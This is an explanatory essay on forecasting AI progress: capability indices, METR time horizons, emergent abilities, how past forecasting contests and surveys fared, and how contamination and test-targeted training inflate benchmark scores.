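### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark gives a useful trend for only a year or two before its scores reach the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) therefore puts about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale, which Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

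Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Ignoring lucky guesses, the expected score p follows logit(p) = a(C − D). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the published scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

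If C rises by the same amount each year, log-odds on each benchmark rise in a straight line, at a rate equal to the benchmark's slope multiplied by the yearly growth in C. For OSWorld, the calculated rate was 2.1 units a year.

The index reduces a model to one number, which is sometimes a poor summary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that a single factor accounts for 92% of the variation between models on four benchmarks in the year to March 2024, and 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure rests on only four models, but such a fall would be expected if reasoning models had gained much more in mathematics than in general knowledge. In that case, the average trend can be right and still give the wrong date for a particular skill.

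Since late 2024 the index's best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report. The best public score then rose above the trend. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder, July 2026) gave Claude Fable 5, released in June, a score of 161, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 11 November) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a gain of 13 points in five months, compared with about 6 on the trend. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the other top model.

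The break could be a single jump or the start of a steeper slope, and the two change forecasts differently. Suppose a task needs a model 28 points better than today's, which would take two years at the old rate of 14 points a year. If models have gained a one-off 7 points and then return to the old rate, it would take eighteen months. If the rate has doubled, it would take one year, and the time forecast for every other task would also be halved.

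Anthropic's internal figures support the steeper slope. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined them this autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

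The speed-up may be overstated. METR says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its rivals, which raises a company's rate of improvement without advancing the frontier. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so a few more releases should show whether the public trend has changed.

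### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure replaces the percentage with a length of time. A percentage stops at 100, but tasks can always get longer, so in principle the curve never has to flatten. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists attempt each task. The average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. For some tasks, experts estimate it instead.
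2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% version.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original version. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

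*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 managed tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 managed 4-minute tasks, o1 40-minute tasks and GPT-5 tasks of about 3 hours. On a logarithmic scale these points lie close to a straight line, so METR fits a constant doubling time. METR also tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a curve that accelerates towards infinity, but neither fitted the data up to March 2025 as well.

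METR's March 2025 task suite had 170 tasks and gave a horizon doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 METR moved to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, while the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new tasks, against 165 on the old ones. Most of the models were the same, but the new tasks lowered the GPT-4 versions' horizons by 35% to 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

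The starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. In the January version, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extrapolates from that horizon to a 40-hour working week using each of METR's three doubling times.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Date of a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | June 2027 |
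| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | December 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2026 |

Models could finish week-long tasks by September 2026 at the latest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, can finish tasks of about a working week. The fastest trend came closest to that date, but this doesn't prove it was the right one. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and the 131-day trend gives July 2026 if it starts from 729 minutes. METR had also changed its tasks again by the time it measured Astra.

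The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic rewards. Companies were spending more on this every year, but that spending cannot outgrow the rest of the budget for long. The slowdown has not happened yet. Faisal puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

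Other forecasters use the Epoch index to estimate horizons that nobody has measured. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, in line with METR's trend since 2023. Similarly, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Panels of forecasters have also published horizon predictions.

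### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

Fitting the logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent passes nearly every task, the data show that its horizon is long but not how long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took a person eight hours or less. Even the January version had only 31 longer tasks, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them.

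In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans about sixteen months of progress. The result was consistent with either a sharp acceleration or no progress since the previous autumn. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

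Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks ran out only because METR's headline measure uses a 50% success threshold, which is a good point. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, so these two points imply that the model's odds of success are 16 divided by the task's length in hours. Its horizon would then be about 50 minutes at 95% reliability and about 10 minutes at 99%. These last two figures are guesses, since METR's suite has too few suitable tasks to measure them.

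METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, as it has at 80%. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the date but doesn't change the growth rate. A 99% horizon of 10 minutes would take between six and seven doublings to reach 16 hours, or roughly two and a half years at 131 days each. For work in which one mistake in a hundred is too many, this later date is the more relevant forecast.

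METR published a replacement for its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful.

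### When the score is zero

When every model so far has scored zero on a task, the scores give no trend to extrapolate. For such tasks, Erdil instead considers the computing needed to imitate the brain, but this gives only a rough probability of human-level AI as a whole. Researchers have spent several years studying whether measures more closely tied to a task could show that an ability is coming.

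The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said that no one could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion.

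Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused most of these jumps. Exact-match scoring gives zero to an answer with one wrong digit, just as it does to gibberish. When they gave credit for each correct part of an answer, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. To confirm the explanation, they made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition programs by deliberately scoring them harshly.

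To see how this affects a forecast, suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and its log-odds on each step rise by 2.1 a year, the rate from OSWorld.

| Year | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 89% | 31% |
| 4 | 99% | 86% |

The model improves at a constant rate. Someone who records only whole tasks sees almost no progress for two years, then a jump from 0.1% to 31%. Extrapolating that jump in log-odds gives over 99% for the fourth year, which is too high. Someone who records individual steps can predict in the second year that the model will pass half of the tasks about fifteen months later.

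Wei responded to this criticism by saying that people want exact answers in arithmetic. He is right, and a model that gets nine steps out of ten right may be useless. The jump in usefulness is therefore real, but forecasters need a different score from users, because partial credit can reveal the jump before it happens.

Designers of agent tests increasingly publish both full-completion and partial-credit scores. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, this successor to OSWorld came out in June 2026 and has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its leaderboard gives the share of tasks a model finishes completely and the average share of checkpoints it passes. If the completion rate is near zero but the checkpoint average is climbing, models are making progress on the tasks even though they almost never finish one.

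Partial credit is not always available, and later research looked for other early signs. In a paper presented in 2025, Schaeffer and a larger group asked why multiple-choice scores remained hard to predict even though the tests involve no long chain of steps. The probability that a model gives to the right answer changes fairly predictably as models grow. But whether the model picks that answer also depends on the probability it gives to each wrong answer, which changes much less regularly.

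*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) uses small models to predict when larger ones will gain an ability. A small model that fails a task may succeed after brief extra training on a few examples of it, and the fewer examples it needs, the closer models should be to succeeding without the extra training. On four standard tests, this method in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a fourfold increase gives less than a year's warning.

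A model may show a behaviour so rarely that it never appears in a test of a thousand questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely a model was to produce such a behaviour on each question, even when it didn't, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many questions. This helps a forecaster tell whether a score of zero means the model almost never shows the behaviour or never does.

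When none of these methods applies, a score of zero can still give a minimum wait if we assume a rate of progress from another benchmark. DeepSeek R1 solved 0 of the 45 disguised Sokoban puzzles, so with 95% confidence its true success rate was below 6.4%, or −2.7 in log-odds. If log-odds rose by 2.1 a year, as on OSWorld, the best score seven months later would be at most 19%. GPT-5 scored 16%, which is within that limit. At the same rate, reaching 80% would take at least 1.9 years from R1's release.

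The borrowed rate can be badly wrong. On the same harness, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.4% in May 2026 to 62.7% in September. That is 6 log-odds units in four months, about nine times OSWorld's pace, partly because the scoring rule hides early progress, much as the ten-step task does. METR's researchers graded the AI-designed evaluations by hand, so the designs' average grade could rise for some time before anyone calls a design useful.

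## Records of forecasts made before the results were known

The OSWorld extrapolation was almost exactly right, but it uses scores that are now public. Someone who knows the result can choose a benchmark, a starting date and a curve that would have predicted it. Writing a forecast down beforehand commits the forecaster to a test, a date and a number. Records of these forecasts also include the questions on which little happened, which lists of AI's successes tend to leave out.

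The most useful records include probabilities as well as a best guess, because the probabilities show whether forecasters were as unsure as they should have been. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the ranges they gave with 80% confidence contain the result.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where people earn money for accurate predictions. Entrants forecast what the best score would be on 30 June of each of the next four years on four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, a video test called Something Something v2, and the test of adversarial images described earlier. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes.

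*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts from a contest with the results in June 2022. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on the video test and somewhat slower on adversarial images.

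Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% score on the day of the deadline. Had it done so a day later, the forecast would have looked far more accurate, but the result would have been just as surprising, because the entrants had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that optimistic.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain the misses. Eli Lifland, one of the entrants, thought it might explain the miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

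Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with the results for June 2023. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Their median in mid-2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

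A reader commented that he had skipped the MMLU questions in two contests because he knew GPT-4's score months before it was public. Some apparent failures to foresee progress therefore happen because forecasters don't know what laboratories have already done.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and climate, and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

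The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

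If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give about a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. Assuming independence exaggerates the failure, because the same few advances in language models lay behind several of the results. If all four depended on a single cause, the chance of all four could be as high as each group's smallest figure, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters look badly wrong either way. The experts look badly wrong if the results were independent, but only somewhat unlucky if they had a single cause.

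Both the superforecasters and the experts greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so the superforecasters did not underestimate new technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

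Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. Even so, the results support starting a forecast from the trend and departing from it only for a definite reason.

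Some forecasters were working from outdated results on MATH. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, though Minerva had reached 50% around the time they were forecasting. They raised their figures in the final round.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led surveys asking hundreds or thousands of AI researchers when certain tasks will become feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, noted that the researchers expected many milestones within a decade, so their reliability could be checked against what happened.

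Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked 32 tasks six and a half years after the survey. The experts had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.19. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore soon changed two verdicts, and the corrected version gives a score of 0.21.

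The experts predicted the overall pace well. When Levermore shifted all their dates 1.5 times sooner or later, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. The experts were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which matches the nine successes the experts expected, would have scored about 0.22 if AI achieved ten. Levermore's method rounds the experts' probabilities down, so this comparison may slightly understate their accuracy.

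The next survey, in 2022, was much less accurate. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the 2016 experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. By his count, nine of the milestones in the 2022 survey had already happened or soon did, and the experts had predicted all nine too late. Eight came earlier than the experts' 90% ranges allowed. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

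Alexander suspects that the 2016 experts were partly lucky. People may answer such questions by picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten for a moderately hard task, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved about three years later, whereas it would have moved six years if experts had kept giving the same number of years and not at all if they had kept the same dates. An answer of "about seven years" for high-school essays was exactly right in 2016, but a similar habit in 2022 was bound to miss something that was months away.

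The 2022 experts also did poorly at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do each task and how soon it did. The task they expected soonest was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The 2016 experts had expected this by 2020, but no program had managed it when Alexander wrote.

The answers also change with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. It asked some for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and others for the chance of this by given years. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. A gap that large makes any single date from these surveys very uncertain.

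The 2023 respondents, who had seen ChatGPT, moved their dates an average of one year earlier. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey still had later dates than in 2016. The forecasts missed most clearly in mathematics. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem by 2050. As described earlier, models had solved several hundred open problems by October 2026. The respondents also didn't expect publishable theorems until 2045, but that milestone is harder to date because a model must think up the theorems as well as prove them.

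### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress in 2025, and 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 partway through, which allowed Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, to compare the answers before and after the news. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Epoch AI set out the results:

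| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

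(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of an expert's reference solution.)

These forecasts look much better than those from 2021, but the near-perfect ones for RE-Bench and FrontierMath need some qualification. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 points too low before o3 and around 10 points too high afterwards. The combined figure was almost exact partly because these errors cancelled.

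Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations to find out why people's forecast for Cybench had been 20 points too low. Some had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey materials also wrongly gave the best existing score as 35%, because Binksmith and colleagues didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45% for o1. If people had predicted the same gain in log-odds from 45%, their forecast would have been about 71%, which would have removed nearly half of the error.

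The forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by 7 points. They argued that coding suited reasoning models, that companies trained hard for this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with all three arguments and finds the result slightly puzzling. Faulty questions don't seem to be the cause, because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

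The starting score may explain more of the forecast's error than Epoch AI allows. o3's 71.7% came from the best of five attempts at each problem, but Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts, so the best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. The forecast of 88% is 1.06 log-odds units above 71.7%. The same gain from 62% leads to about 83%, close to the actual result.

The respondents' stated uncertainty was also about right. For those who gave 80% ranges, the range included the result 87% of the time on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, an average of 81%. They did worse on the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the ranges included the result.

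Most respondents had come across the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical observers. That may be why they avoided the large underestimates of earlier years. Within the group, though, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

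People with still more aggressive views made forecasts that were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That is a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. The 72% figure was probably o3's best-of-five score again.

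The group estimates that, across all its measurable predictions, the world moved at about 65% of the scenario's speed. That average depends on how it groups the predictions. The mean of the 15 separate predictions is 75%, but 7 of them concern computing power, and the group prefers to give those less weight. METR's 80% time horizon was at 66% of the pace in the group's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in its corrected model. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario.

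Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting and came third in the AI Digest survey, reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had forecast about a week before o3.

### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey with AI Digest. The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. Cotra has already scored some of the forecasts she published in January.

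Two of her forecasts concern measures from the previous section. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed that in November with a score of 174. She also expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, but by early March she thought that forecast was clearly too low.

Cotra named ten tasks for AI models, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and the five harder ones about 20%. The Planned Obsolescence post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes where they stood on 13 August. Of the easier five, models had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. A short video and a simple story game looked close or probably achieved, and it was unclear whether models could plan a child's birthday party. Of the harder five, Cotra felt that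 models had met the target of a publishable mathematics paper in spirit, although critics doubted that they could write it up well enough. She wouldn't have been very surprised to see a festival-quality short film by the end of the year. Models were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out about right, since they implied four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones. She notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

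Forecasts by specialists who follow AI from a greater distance have been much too low. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, collects probabilities from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, participants forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

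The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was low even given what they could have known in April. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR's trend since 2023 had a doubling time of 131 days, which would have led to 5.8 hours. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would pass 8 hours by 2030, but the same trend, continued from the May measurement, reaches 8 hours in early November 2026.

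An earlier round, in November and December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the round closed, so the 2030 forecast came true about five years early.

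That miss is less striking than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The leading models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But forecasters were predicting the best score by any model, and they should have allowed for the fact that the best of many models will often score well above its true level on such a small test.

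### Why the errors changed direction

Log-odds make the early and later forecasts comparable. On that scale, the 2021 contest's forecast for MATH was 1.9 units too low. That is about eleven months of progress at OSWorld's pace of 2.1 units a year, and the forecast covered less than a year. The largest error in 2025 was 1.0 unit on Cybench, or about six months of progress at the same pace, and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 0.5 units too high.

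The 2021 miss on MMLU was only about 0.5 units, slightly smaller than the 2025 miss on OSWorld. The MMLU miss counted as a bad failure because the forecasters had been so confident, whereas most of the OSWorld ranges were wide enough to include the result. Forecasts had therefore improved by 2025 partly because forecasters admitted more uncertainty.

Timing explains another part. The large underestimates came just before a new method or a much stronger model, such as Minerva in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. In the 2025 survey, most people answered after o3, when the starting figures already included its gains. Those who answered before o3 underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The errors also depended on who was forecasting. The LEAP experts' forecasts were too low in late 2025, when *AI 2027* had just forecast too much progress, so the field as a whole does not seem to have learned to forecast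 AI.

Few of these questions are independent. The 2021 contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey together include about 15 scored results on AI benchmarks and competitions. Six of these are from MATH and MMLU, and a handful of models produced nearly all 15. If the results amount to four separate surprises, and unbiased forecasters are equally likely to be too high or too low each time, they would be too low all four times with a probability of one in sixteen. That is suggestive but hardly proof of a lasting bias.

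It takes about 30 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time from one whose ranges contain it 65% of the time, and the three exercises supply only half that many. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of each type of forecaster's accuracy. Nearly all the questions so far have also been about tests on which some model had already scored above zero, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can forecast progress on a task at which every model still fails.

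## Whether a solved benchmark means the capability has arrived

A count of solved benchmarks predicts that models will solve more benchmarks. Most people who ask about a missing capability want to know something else, such as whether a model will soon be able to run an experiment or keep a company's accounts, and a score is only a proxy for that. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

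A benchmark score depends on the model's real quality, systematic bias, random error, and the benchmark's validity, which falls as models outgrow the test or learn its contents. A score can rise because the model is better or because the bias is larger. If the bias tends to grow with each generation of models, scores pass their thresholds before the abilities do, and a base rate taken from scores overstates how often models soon gain the abilities.

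The bias comes mainly from test questions in the training data, training aimed at the test's format, and tasks narrower than the work they are meant to represent.

### Test questions in the training data

Models learn from web text that includes old tests and their answers, so a model may remember an answer it was supposed to work out. This is called contamination. Scores usually fall when a harder test replaces a saturated one, but *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* points out that the drop could come either from the added difficulty or from contamination that had inflated the old scores. Telling these causes apart requires new questions of known difficulty.

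The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, has new questions every year. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 questions as soon as they came out and compared the results with scores on the 2024 questions, which had been online for a year. It used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the old questions than this adjustment predicted, and a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ scored nearly 60 points higher.

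Suppose a model scores 80% on a contaminated test but would score between 60% and 70% on new questions. At OSWorld's pace of 2.1 log-odds units a year, later models would need another three to six months to reach 80% on new questions. On a benchmark that gains only 4 percentage points a year, they would need two and a half to five years.

The strongest models seem to depend less on memorisation than weaker ones. When researchers at Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in 2024 to match those in GSM8K, some smaller models did noticeably worse on the new ones, while the leading models did about equally well on both. But leading models still memorise some benchmark material. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. To prevent memorisation,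 Artificial Analysis raised the share of tests hidden from developers in its overall index from 20% to 45% over two updates, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

### Training aimed at the format

A developer can also train a model on many new problems in the style of a test. Even if the test questions stay secret, the score may rise faster than the general skill, much as a pupil who drills past papers improves more at the exam than at the subject.

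This may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored around 20%. But on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to The Decoder.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, objected that these results do not rule out a broad gain in reasoning. Opus 4.8 had also won some of the ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total score, so the one Witness game on which Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor could be an isolated lapse. He is right about that game, but the comparison across all of Witness is harder to explain as an isolated lapse.

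Ning compares this pattern with the history of coding tests. Developers first trained models to do well on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, then on harder and more varied ones, which led to today's coding agents. If he is right, a score that rises because of targeted training may be an early sign of the ability. In coding, the ability took about two years to follow. HumanEval saturated in 2023, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified passed 80% in late 2025.

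### Tasks narrower than the work

Even an accurate score on new questions may be a poor measure of whether a model can do a job if the questions cover only the well-defined parts of it. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the best-known attempt to avoid this problem. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from nursing to real estate, supplied tasks from their own jobs along with the work they had produced. A typical task took them about seven hours. Other professionals in the same field compare a model's work with the human's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

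Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results with just under 48%. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 83% in March 2026. Models tested on GDPval receive complete instructions and the relevant files, and they submit one answer. At work, finding out what the client wants and which files matter is often a large part of the job, so these scores don't show that models now do most professional work as well as people.

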